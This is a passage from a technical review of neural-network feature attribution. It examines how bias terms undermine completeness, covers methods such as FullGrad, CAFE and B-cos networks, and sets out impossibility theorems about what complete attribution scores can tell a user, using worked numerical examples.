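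Smoothness may partly explain that result. Removing pixels according to a smooth map takes out whole areas and creates fewer edges than using a speckled one. Grabska-Barwińska ranked the pixels of an image by a map made for a different image, and found that maps combining several layers still allowed more of the image to be removed than single-layer maps did. Since neither kind of map carried information about the image being tested, the advantage of the combined maps must come from their texture.

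The remove-and-retrain test avoids some of this difficulty. Srinivas and Fleuret removed the highest-ranked pixels from every image in CIFAR-100, trained a new 9-layer VGG network on the damaged images and measured its accuracy. If the map found the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall a lot. FullGrad lowered accuracy more than the other methods, averaged over three runs. But the new network can learn from cues that the original ignored, including the positions of the missing pixels, so this is not quite a test of the original network.

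Neither test checks the signs. The reviewer asked for one that does, because an earlier method, guided backpropagation, produced attractive maps that hardly depended on the class being explained. Srinivas and Fleuret added a digit-flipping test, which removes pixels from a handwritten 8 to make the network classify it as a 3. They also repeated the test that removes low-ranked pixels, using handwritten digits. Both versions of FullGrad in the table skip the rescaling step.

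| Method | Shift from 8 to 3, in log-odds (higher is better) | Output change, 50% of pixels removed (lower is better) | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad, absolute values | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad, signs kept | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

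On digit flipping, the unsigned map did worse than the plain gradient, and the signed map did best. The spreads around these averages were about 18 to 21 for every method except random removal, so the ranking of the leading methods is uncertain. On pixel removal, the unsigned map beat the signed one, and integrated gradients beat both. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that integrated gradients do well on digits because removed pixels are black, like the background. With a black baseline, every background pixel scores zero, and blackening a pixel that is already black doesn't change the image.

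Srinivas and Fleuret advise users to choose ψ by the measure that matters for their application. Full gradients need no baseline, but the map requires a choice of processing, which can reverse the order of the results.

Grabska-Barwińska's hidden-activation maps beat both the bias maps and a version of FullGrad on VGG-16. The paper attributes FullGrad's success to combining evidence from many layers rather than to the exact decomposition. The version of FullGrad it tested combined the bias shares by layer instead of by channel, so this was not a direct test of FullGrad. The comparison of hidden-activation maps with bias maps within each layer doesn't have this problem, and it is strong evidence that bias shares are not the best basis for an attribution map.

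### Passing the bias shares down to the features

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes instead assign the constants to the features. Their method, bias backpropagation, starts with the output's bias term. At each step down the network, it divides a unit's bias credit among the units below it and adds the share from each lower unit's own bias term. At the input, the features' portions sum to b(x), and adding them to gradient times input gives scores that sum to f(x).

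A rule has to say how each unit divides its credit, and they propose three. The first rests on the idea of compensation. If a unit's bias term is negative, the rule supposes that the positive contributions to the unit were too large and sends more of the credit to the largest of them. If the bias term is positive, more goes to the most negative contributions. The fraction for input q is

exp(s_q / T) / Σ exp(s_r / T), where s_q = −sign(bias) · (contribution of q)

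with the sum over all inputs r that contribute something. The temperature T controls how unequal the division is, and the experiments set it to 1.

In the worked example, the hidden unit has a credit of −1, the sum of its own −2 and the output's 1. Features x₁ and x₂ contribute 3 and 2 to the unit's total, so they receive 73% and 27% of the credit. Their scores are 3 − 0.73 = 2.27 and 2 − 0.27 = 1.73, which sum to 4.

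The exponential makes the split depend on scale. If we multiply the hidden unit's weights and bias term by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function, but the contributions become 30 and 20, and x₁ receives almost all of the credit. The scores still have the correct sum, but they become (2, 2), so the two features that ranked first and second are now tied.

Wang and colleagues found that their bias maps highlighted different pixels from gradient maps. On ImageNet, 55% to 59% of the pixels in the top tenth of a bias map, depending on the rule, were missing from the top tenth of the gradient map. On STL-10, a smaller collection of photographs, 44% to 51% were missing. For a photograph of a fireguard, the bias map highlighted both the fire and the guard, while the gradient map highlighted only the guard.

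They conclude that the two kinds of map are complementary. But two unrelated maps would differ on about 90% of such pixels, so these maps overlap a good deal. The percentages also don't show whether the pixels where they differ are informative. The digit-flipping test is better evidence. Bias backpropagation did about as well on it as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, so its maps depend on the class.

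### CAFE, which scores the bias terms separately

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also scores the bias terms separately, but changes how features are scored to account for inputs that cancel each other. For example, the unit ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂) is off at (1, 1), so gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero, even though setting x₂ to zero would raise the output to 0.9.

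CAFE (conflict-aware feature-wise explanations) scores positive and negative effects separately, with one pair of scores for each feature and one pair for all the network's bias terms together. A constant c between 0 and 1 sets how much of a cancelled effect to count.

At (3, 1) in the worked example, with a baseline of zero, CAFE gives the two features scores of 3 and 2, and it gives the bias terms a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 2, whatever the value of c. These scores match the full gradients. At (1, 0), the hidden unit's total is −1, so it is off, and full gradients give the whole output of 1 to the output's bias term. With c = 1, CAFE also gives x₁ a score of 1 and adds 1 to the negative score of the bias terms. The extra scores cancel in the sum, but they show that x₁ would have turned the unit on without the hidden bias term.

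CAFE satisfies a third version of completeness, in which the scores sum to the network's output minus what the same network would return at the baseline with all its bias terms set to zero. For a ReLU network and a zero baseline, the subtracted value is zero, so the scores for features and bias terms together sum to the full output.

Dejl and colleagues perturbed the inputs in seven tabular datasets, such as credit and medical records, and measured how well each method's feature scores predicted the change in output. With c = 0.5, CAFE matched or beat every comparably fast method on ordinary networks. The gain was sometimes substantial. On larger perturbations of home-loan data, CAFE had an error of 30.2, compared with 36.3 for integrated gradients. On income data the gain was negligible, with errors of 51.84 for CAFE and 51.85 for gradient times input.

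The version with c = 0 still scores the bias terms separately but ignores cancelled effects, and its errors were identical to those of gradient times input on six of the seven datasets. The improvement therefore comes from the treatment of conflicts. The test doesn't use the bias scores, so it can't show whether they are useful.

CAFE can also report conflicts that make no difference to the output. The function ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)) is zero for every x, but at x = 1, with c = 1, CAFE gives x a score of 1 and the bias term −1. CAFE applies its rule to one unit at a time, so it doesn't account for the next unit blocking the effect.

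### What a bias share tells a user

The reviewer's broadest objection was that most people who want an explanation want to know about the input. A list of every hidden activation would also account for the output, but nobody would find it useful. Full gradients are somewhere between that list and a map of the input features.

The objection is strongest for tabular data. A bias share in an image at least has a position, but in a loan application no position connects a hidden unit's bias term to income or age. The applicant therefore learns only what gradient times input already shows, plus how much of the score gradient times input leaves out. Bias backpropagation does assign the bias terms' contribution to income and age, but how it divides the credit depends on a rule that the network doesn't supply.

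Dejl and colleagues suggest that a large bias score could expose predictions driven mainly by bias terms rather than by the input. This warning sign is useful but ambiguous, because a large score can mean either that the input had little effect on the output or that it affected the output by switching units on and off. In the saturation example, the bias term gets the entire output even though the input determined it. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the effective bias alone could classify many images correctly.

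The exact list is more clearly useful to someone debugging a network, because it shows which layers' constants contribute most to an output. It is still unclear whether the list helps anyone else, and Dejl and colleagues call for user studies on whether showing the effects of bias terms improves people's understanding of a model.

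## Networks built without bias terms

In a network without bias terms, the second sum in the full-gradient identity, which holds the bias contributions, disappears, so gradient times input adds up to the output exactly. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove a stronger result in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, showing that gradient times input on such a network equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. These integrated gradients can therefore be computed with one backward pass instead of dozens or hundreds.

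### Why the two methods coincide

A network is homogeneous if multiplying its input by any positive number α multiplies its output by α. A ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous by the scaling argument behind full gradients, because it has no constants that must be scaled along with the input. Max pooling, which passes on the largest of a group of values, preserves homogeneity because scaling doesn't change which value is largest. A single bias term can destroy it, because doubling x in ax + b doubles ax but leaves b unchanged.

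The proof covers functions of any degree k of at least 1, meaning that

f(αx) = αᵏ · f(x)

Differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢ. By the chain rule, the left side becomes α times the slope at αx, and the right side becomes αᵏ times the slope at x. Dividing by α gives

∂f/∂xᵢ(αx) = αᵏ⁻¹ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

With a baseline of zero, the path of integrated gradients consists of exactly these points αx, so

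φᵢ = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(αx) dα = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

The slope may not exist at the origin, but a single point doesn't affect an integral. For a ReLU network without bias terms, k is 1, so gradient times input and integrated gradients agree. Scaling the input by a positive number can't change the sign of a unit's total, so the whole path lies in one linear region, where the slopes are constant. The factor 1/k matters for functions such as x₁x₂, which has degree 2. At (3, 1) its output is 3. Gradient times input gives (3, 3), which sums to twice the output, while integrated gradients give (1.5, 1.5), which sums to the output.

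Deleting both constants from the worked example leaves

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

At (3, 1), the function without biases outputs 5, its slopes are (1, 2), and both methods give (3, 2). The original function output 4 there, and integrated gradients gave (1.8, 1.2). The two sets of scores are for different functions, so the new scores don't correct the old ones. At (1, 0), both functions return 1. In the original, that 1 is the output's bias term and x₁ scores zero under either method, while in the new function x₁ accounts for all of it.

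Some disagreements between methods remain in networks without bias terms. For positive features, min(x₁, x₂) equals ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has no bias terms. Integrated gradients still give the whole output to the smaller feature, and the Shapley value still splits it equally. Dejl and colleagues' example of cancelling inputs, ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), has no bias terms either, and both features still score zero.

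### What removing the bias terms costs

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without bias terms. Their ResNet-50 was a variant that trains without normalisation layers, which could have reintroduced constants. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five with the highest scores. The gap is the average difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients, as a percentage of the latter.

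| Network | Top-5 accuracy with bias terms (%) | Top-5 accuracy without (%) | Gap with bias terms (%) | Gap without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 | 79.0 | 1.2 |
| VGG16 | 90.44 | 90.25 | 97.8 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56 | 91.12 | 93.8 | 0.0 |

Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points. The small gaps that remain come from the numerical integration.

On the AlexNet without bias terms, gradient times input also did as well in ablation tests as integrated gradients with 128 steps, because the two methods are equivalent on such a network when the baseline is zero. But Hesse and colleagues didn't include gradient times input on the ordinary AlexNet in that comparison, so the results don't show how much removing the bias terms improved the attribution maps.

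Some other networks lose more accuracy without bias terms. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* includes eleven conventional image classifiers trained without bias terms in their convolution and normalisation layers. Judging by its figures, top-1 accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point for VGG-11, 6 for DenseNet-161 and 7 for ResNet-101. Differences in training may explain part of the drop, because the accuracies with bias terms are published figures from another source. Hesse and colleagues themselves advise checking first whether a given model can do without its bias terms.

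Homogeneity also protects a network's accuracy when images lose contrast. Hesse and colleagues multiplied the ImageNet images by smaller and smaller factors, which lowers their contrast. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply, while the accuracy of the version without bias terms didn't change. Without bias terms, scaling an image scales every class score by the same factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same and the attribution scores keep their proportions. The network does become less confident, because the softmax depends on the differences between class scores, and those shrink. Changing the brightness can still change the predicted class, because it adds to the pixel values instead of multiplying them.

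Lee and Chang (2021), in *Attribution Mask*, applied the same idea to networks with batch normalisation. Their "no implicit bias" model drops the bias terms and the averages that batch normalisation subtracts, and keeps only activation functions that add no constant, such as the ReLU. They then multiplied each image by its attribution map several times and classified the result. With one kind of map, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 99.8% to 99.9%. However, they computed each map for the correct class, so the result is less impressive than it sounds, because multiplying by the map could add information about that class to the image.

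### Training with constraints on the attributions

A fast method matters most when every training step needs attributions. Erion and colleagues trained networks this way, penalising them for undesirable attributions. Hesse and colleagues repeated one of those experiments, in which a network predicts from medical records whether a person will be alive ten years later. The penalty favours attributions concentrated on few features, which helps the network generalise when it is trained on only 100 people.

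Over 200 such samples, gradient times input on a network without bias terms beat the other methods that need one gradient per step. Expected gradients needed about 32 references per step to match it, and did slightly better with more. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a training step with 32 references took 1.12 seconds, about 130 times as long as the 0.0086 seconds for the single-pass scores, and used 3.46 times as much memory.

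### B-cos networks

Scores that sum correctly can still look like noise, and the slopes of a ReLU network often do. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, therefore changed the layers as well as removing the bias terms. A B-cos unit scales its weights to a vector ŵ of length 1 and computes

output = (ŵ·x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹

where cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. With a larger B, the extra factor shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. The output can never exceed the length of the input, and it reaches that limit only when the two line up. Training the network to produce high scores for the right classes therefore pushes its weights to resemble the patterns it has to recognise.

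A single unit with B = 2, weights in the direction (1, 2) and the input (3, 1) has a weighted sum ŵ·x of 2.24. The angle between the weights and the input is 45 degrees, so the cosine is 0.71 and the output is 1.58. This is equivalent to applying the weights 0.71 · ŵ = (0.32, 0.63) to the input, which gives contributions of (0.95, 0.63) that sum to the output.

A whole layer works the same way. For a given input a, it multiplies a by a matrix W̃(a), whose rows are the scaled-down weights, and adds nothing. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers together gives one matrix for the whole network:

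f(x) = W̃_L(a_L) ⋯ W̃₂(a₂) W̃₁(x) x = W(x)x

The summary is complete because there is no leftover constant. The contribution of feature i to a class is xᵢ times the i-th entry in that class's row of W(x).

However, W(x) differs from the gradient because the cosine also depends on the input, and the B-cos summary treats it as fixed. In the example, raising x₂ turns the input towards the weights and raising x₁ turns it away, and the gradient includes this effect. Gradient times input therefore gives (0.47, 1.11) instead of (0.95, 0.63). Since scaling the input doesn't change its angle to the weights, the unit is homogeneous and integrated gradients also give (0.47, 1.11). Both pairs sum to 1.58 but rank the two features in opposite orders. Böhle and colleagues can fairly say that W(x) is the matrix the network applies, but completeness alone doesn't favour its attributions over the gradient's.

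*B-cos Alignment* tests its maps mainly by placing nine images of different classes in a three-by-three grid and measuring how much of the positive attribution for a class falls on the right image. An even spread would score 11%. B-cos maps scored 90.2% on a B-cos ResNet-50. Integrated gradients scored about 58% on the same network and about 27% on a conventional ResNet-50. A high score means that the maps point to the right image, which is useful to a reader but doesn't prove that the individual attribution values are right.

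### Later versions and their accuracy

The 2022 networks had no normalisation layers and took up to 60% longer to train and run than conventional ones. *B-cos Alignment* restores normalisation without its constants, dropping the learned shift and, for batch normalisation, the stored average. Layer normalisation can still subtract an average because it computes that average from the current input, which makes the subtraction another weighted sum. The paper also extends the method to vision transformers, where the smallest models lost the most accuracy.

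In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert trained conventional networks into B-cos networks instead of training them from scratch. They set the bias terms to zero and B to 2 at once, then continue training. On average, conversion was 5.2 times as fast as training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy. Five of the twelve converted networks were also more accurate than the conventional networks they came from, though the conventional networks had not had the extra training.

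One comparison isolates the effect of the bias terms. A ResNet-18 converted with its bias terms scored 47.2% on the grid test, and one converted without them scored 87.6%. Both had the same B and starting weights, and their accuracy was almost equal (71.2% and 71.5%).

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) did the same for BERT and two related language models. Accuracy fell by about 1% on news topics and hate speech and by 4.21% on film reviews. The choice between W(x) and the gradient also matters in practice. On the news data, masking the words that the B-cos maps ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by an average of 64 percentage points, compared with 27 for gradient times input on the same network.

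The newest version is for graph networks, which take in nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, tested it on graphs where they knew which nodes determined the class. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, they measured the overlap between the highest-scoring nodes and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The B-cos maps scored 0.91, while integrated gradients on a conventional network scored 0.63 and took about 80 times as long. Groß and colleagues point out that the overlap measures whether a map looks right, not whether it reflects what the network computed. When links have their own features, the network adds those features to its signals but the map gives them no score, which is the same problem that bias terms cause.

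| Source | Network and data | Conventional | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Böhle and colleagues | ResNet-34, ImageNet | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Böhle and colleagues | Inception-v3, ImageNet | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| *B-cos Alignment* | Smallest vision transformer, ImageNet | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| *B-cos Alignment* | Largest vision transformer, ImageNet | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| Arya and colleagues | ResNet-18, converted, ImageNet | 69.8% | 71.5% |
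| Arya and colleagues | ResNet-50 with stronger starting weights, converted, ImageNet | 80.9% | 77.3% |
| Groß and colleagues | Graph network, cancer-screening compounds (F1 score) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Groß and colleagues | Graph network, handwritten digits (F1 score) | 0.86 | 0.93 |

### Constants that come back

A network without bias terms may still need a constant, and it can build one from any part of the input that never changes. *B-cos Alignment* describes networks that built one from the edges of the image. The edges made a large positive contribution to every class score, and the networks used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps were accurate, but they highlighted the border of every image. New training targets that no longer rewarded strongly negative scores for the wrong classes moved the highlights back to the objects.

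The map also leaves out some constants in B-cos networks. During training, a fixed number is added to every class score so that an input of zeros gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C. The map covers only the score before this addition. Vision transformers add a learned position embedding to each image patch, and the map omits the contributions of these embeddings, so it is not complete.

### What the design rules out

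Without its constant of 50,000, the flat-price model would have to make the price proportional to the size. Similarly, a network without bias terms must output zero for an input of zeros, and a sigmoid turns that zero into a probability of 50%. If a hospital rescales its data so that zero is the average, the network has to give the average patient a 50% risk of even a rare disease.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but their medical experiment hardly tests it. Removing the bias terms made almost no difference to how well the network ranked people by their chance of survival, but adding a constant to everyone's score would not change a ranking. The features were also one-hot encoded, so each category had its own feature, equal to 1 if the category applied and 0 if not. Because exactly one feature in each group is 1, a network without bias terms can still add a constant by giving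 every feature in the group the same weight.

The baseline is also fixed at zero. Comparing the input with any other baseline requires integrating along a path again, because the equality holds only for paths from the origin. Features with a value of zero still score zero.

B-cos networks for images reduce this problem by giving each pixel six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of them. A black pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can score as highly as a white one. But a colour value and its complement always sum to 1, so the encoding gives the network another source of constants.

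Finally, the approach needs a network without bias terms. Some language models already lack them, but most networks would need retraining or conversion. As with Grabska-Barwińska's retrained ResNet-50, the map then describes the new network, not the original. That matters little to someone designing a new model, but a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan last year needs a map of the network it used for that decision.

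## Does adding up to the output make an attribution correct?

The two sets of scores for the B-cos unit in the previous section both added up correctly but had opposite rankings, so completeness alone can't make an attribution correct. Several theorems show how little completeness guarantees and which other properties it conflicts with. Its defenders reply that critics often expect complete scores to measure something they aren't meant to measure.

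### One equation for many scores

Because completeness is a single equation, it constrains the scores very little. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 150,527 of the scores can be anything, as long as the last one makes the total correct.

Rescaling can also make almost any set of scores satisfy the equation. In the worked example, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 1 at (3, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the scores must sum to 3. If someone picks the scores (1, 5) at random, halving them gives (0.5, 2.5), which is complete. Rescaling fails only when the original scores sum to zero, though it reverses every score's sign if their sum and the required total have opposite signs.

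Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. An ablation test that removes pixels in order of rank gives the same result before and after this rescaling, so it can't show whether completeness improved the map.

Attributions can also add up to the correct total and still miss features that matter. For the cancelling inputs in ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), integrated gradients with a zero baseline give two zeros, while the Shapley value gives 0.45 and −0.45. Both pairs correctly sum to zero, but only the Shapley scores show that the features work against each other. Dejl and colleagues found that, on average, 49% of the units in their fully connected networks took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods miss.

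### Why the sum needs a baseline

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* uses the constant network from the first section to prove that completeness needs a baseline. The network's scores should all be zero, but its output isn't zero, so they can't add up to it.

Even with a baseline, no method can always satisfy both completeness and a stricter version of the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that has no effect near the input. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the stricter axiom requires a score of zero, but completeness with a baseline of 0 requires a score of 1.

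The paper concludes that the usual axioms are too restrictive and keeps only linearity. For two features that each range from 0 to 1, one method it derives scores x₁ by holding x₁ at its value and averaging the output as x₂ ranges from 0 to 1. If a network always returns 5, each feature scores 5, even though neither affects the output. The score therefore describes the typical output at that value of x₁ rather than the contribution of x₁.

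### Why a complete map can't stay constant within a region

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that completeness conflicts with a property they call weak dependence, which requires the explanation to stay the same within one linear region of a ReLU network. This requirement may seem reasonable because the slopes stay the same within such a region.

If the scores must literally sum to the output, the conflict is obvious. The output changes as the input moves around the region, unless every slope is zero, so constant scores can't keep the right sum. But under Srinivas and Fleuret's broader definition, some fixed formula need only recover the output from the map and the input. Their proof counts parameters:

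1. In a region, the network is w·x + b, which has D slopes and one constant. That makes D + 1 numbers, while the map has only D scores.
2. A map that stays constant in the region depends only on those D + 1 numbers. Because D scores can't hold them all, two different linear rules, w·x + b and w′·x + b′, must share the same map.
3. The formula sees the same map and the same input in both cases, so it must return the same output for both rules.
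4. Two linear rules that agree throughout a region are identical, which contradicts step 2.

The functions 2x and 2x + 5 both have a slope of 2, so no formula that uses only the slope and x can return the right output for both.

The counting argument proves step 2 only for maps that change continuously with the network's parameters. Without continuity, a map could in principle store two numbers in one score by interleaving their digits, but nobody could read it.

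The proof extends to completeness with a baseline, where the formula also takes the baseline's map as input and must recover the difference between the two outputs. That difference includes b(x) − b(x′), the change in the effective bias. The two exceptions are when the network has no bias terms and when x and x′ lie in the same region, since the change is then zero. Under the broader definition, the obstacle therefore comes entirely from bias terms. Full gradients avoid it by giving the bias terms their own scores.

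### Three rankings under one linear rule

Srinivas and Fleuret also give an example in which integrated gradients rank two features differently at different points in the same linear region. The function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0).

For an input (t, t) with t above 1, a fraction 1/t of the path lies in the lower region, where the slopes are (1, 3), and the rest lies in the upper region, where they are (3, 1). Multiplying the average slopes by t gives scores of 3t − 2 for x₁ and t + 2 for x₂.

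| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (2.5, 3.5) | (4.5, 1.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (4, 4) | (6, 2) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (10, 6) | (12, 4) |

The same linear rule applies at all three inputs, and its slope is three times as large for x₁ as for x₂. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore find it counterintuitive that integrated gradients give x₂ the larger attribution at (1.5, 1.5) and both features equal attributions at (2, 2).

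The example looks less damaging when the function is one that a ReLU network can compute. The original jumps to 0 when only one feature is above 1, which no ReLU network can do. But this network follows the same two rules without a jump:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1)

The features don't interact here, so we can measure each one's contribution by setting it to zero. At (1.5, 1.5), this lowers the output by 2.5 for x₁ and 3.5 for x₂, exactly matching the integrated gradients attributions. The first unit of x₂ adds 3 to the output and each further unit adds only 1, so x₂ has contributed more than x₁ even though a further increase in x₁ would now add more.

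Gradient times input also has the correct sum, because the contributions of the two bias terms, −2 and 2, cancel. Integrated gradients assign the −2 to x₁ and the 2 to x₂, which reverses their ranking at (1.5, 1.5). So bias terms can change a map even where the effective bias is zero, and checking the sum wouldn't reveal the change.

### Removing features in groups

If a score measures a contribution, we might expect the scores of any group of features to sum to the effect of removing that group. Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it when, for every set S of n features,

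Σ φᵢ over the features in S = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero)

When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a baseline of zero. Requiring it for every n is much stricter. With 20 features, 20 scores would have to match 1,048,575 groups.

The methods that Ancona and colleagues compared can meet all these requirements only if the network behaves linearly. These methods are gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, the epsilon rule and occlusion (which scores each feature by the effect of removing it alone). The proof needs only single features and pairs. Each score must equal the effect of removing that feature (n = 1), and the scores of any two features must sum to the effect of removing both (n = 2). If the features interact, these two requirements conflict, as in the worked example.

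The theorem slightly overstates the limit, because its proof shows only that one score per feature can't represent interactions between features. The function x₁² + x₂², for example, is nonlinear but has no interactions. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients give the two features scores of x₁² and x₂², which match the effect of removing either feature or both.

Ancona and colleagues removed 100 random groups of features of each size from an input and measured the correlation between the groups' summed scores and the actual changes in output. They averaged the correlation over a thousand inputs per dataset. Occlusion was best for small groups and worsened as the groups grew. On simple networks, its correlation stayed fairly high for medium-sized groups, but they recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or relevance propagation to capture the joint effects of many features. On a shallow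 network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every group size, which suggests that the network was nearly linear. On Inception-v3, a much more complex image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a feature's effect.

This test doesn't measure the value of completeness either, because multiplying all of an input's scores by a positive number doesn't change the correlation.

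*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, in which "complete" means that a ranking includes every feature. Two equally accurate models can rely on different members of a pair of collinear features, which carry nearly the same information. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between models, so it can't be stable. Leaving the pair unranked would avoid this conflict, but a complete ranking can't do that. The proof has been checked with the Lean proof assistant. The result is a reason not to draw conclusions about the data from one trained model, but an attribution can still be faithful to that model.

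### When curvature is small

Completeness becomes much more restrictive when combined with linearity and the dummy axiom, provided that the network is nearly linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows this by splitting a smooth function into its tangent plane at x and a remainder R:

f(z) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·(z − x) + R(z)

By linearity, the scores for f are the sums of the scores for these parts. The constants score zero. Each remaining term of the tangent plane depends on a single feature, so completeness and the dummy axiom give that feature its slope times its distance from the baseline. Therefore

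φᵢ(f) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ + φᵢ(R)

The first part is gradient times the difference between input and baseline. To bound the second, let M be the largest curvature of f, meaning the fastest rate at which its gradient changes anywhere. If all d features lie between 0 and 1, R is never larger than Md/2. The theorem also assumes that changing a function by at most ε changes the list of scores by at most Lε, measured as the length of a vector. The scores for R then have a length of at most

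L · d · M / 2

For a linear function, M is zero and every such method gives the same scores. Otherwise the bound can be very loose. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, gradient times input gives (1, 1) and the Shapley value gives (½, ½), so the two differ by a vector of length 0.71. The Shapley value satisfies the assumption with L = 2√2, and M is 1, so the bound allows a difference of 2.83. The output never exceeds 1. In an image, d is in the thousands or more.

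In ReLU networks, the slopes jump at the borders between regions, so the curvature there is infinite. The paper proposes smoothing the network slightly, then reducing the smoothing to zero. But the curvature at the borders grows as the smoothing shrinks, so the bound becomes useless in the limit.

Integrated gradients don't satisfy the assumption about L. Suppose we add the ripple 0.01·sin(10,000·(x₁ − x₂)) to a network. No output changes by more than 0.01. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ripple stays at zero, but its slope is 100 in x₁ and −100 in x₂. This raises the score of x₁ by 100 and lowers the score of x₂ by 100, so their sum stays the same. When M is small, unlike in this example, integrated gradients still approach gradient times the difference, because the average slope along the path is then close to the slope at the input.

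### What a user can't infer from complete scores

People often read attributions as evidence about what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring this.

Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise a credit score. Let x be income in some unit, with an actual value of 2 and a baseline of 0, and consider two networks that depend on nothing else:

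A: ReLU(x)

B: 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1)

A and B both return 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input. Income is the only feature to credit, so completeness forces its score to be 2 in both. But raising income to 2.1 raises the output of A to 2.1 and lowers the output of B to 1.9.

Any rule that uses only the attribution must answer "rises" with the same probability p for both networks, so it is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin, fair or weighted. Likewise, by the theorem, a test based on the scores can't guarantee that its sensitivity (how often it detects the behaviour when it is present) and specificity (how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent) sum to more than 1.

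Adding more features doesn't solve the problem. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, integrated gradients and SHAP score each feature by the change in its function's value from the baseline to the input. The other features' scores therefore provide no information about the function for income.

The construction needs two conditions. First, the class of possible networks must be rich enough for a network to change its behaviour near the input and compensate elsewhere without changing the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* calls this a moderate requirement that neural networks easily satisfy. Second, the baseline, or part of the background, must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If it lay just below the input, the score would reflect the behaviour in that neighbourhood and could be used to answer the question. For SHAP,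 the two networks need the same average output over the background, not just the same output at one baseline. The result covers interventional filling but not conditional filling.

The theorem also applies to algorithmic recourse, the problem of finding what a person could change to get a different decision, and to the search for spurious features, such as the snow behind the wolves. A third function shows the danger for an auditor:

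C: 3·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(x − 2)

Suppose a network's only input is income, x, and its output rises from 0 at the baseline to 3 at x = 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2. Completeness requires income to score 0 at x = 2, so an auditor who looked only at that case might conclude that the network ignores income. Checking other cases would expose the mistake, since the score at x = 1 is 3.

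The plain gradient isn't complete, but it distinguishes A from B, with slopes of 1 and −1. In a piecewise linear network, the slope at an input correctly predicts the effect of any change small enough to stay within the same linear region, but this advantage disappears for larger changes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be computing. They prove that gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is not informative if it could be any decision tree. We can infer little about the output elsewhere from the slope at one point unless something limits how quickly the slope can change.

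Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the task and then running the model on the relevant inputs. Two runs, at incomes of 2 and 2.1, answer the applicant's question directly and take less computation than integrated gradients. This method is less convenient when the user doesn't know which of 150,000 pixel values to vary, and running the network on every combination is impossible.

The theorem is about what can happen, and B and C are networks designed to mislead. The theorem doesn't show that attributions from an ordinary trained network are usually no better than guessing. But a user who sees only the scores can't rule out a function like B.

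### The case for completeness

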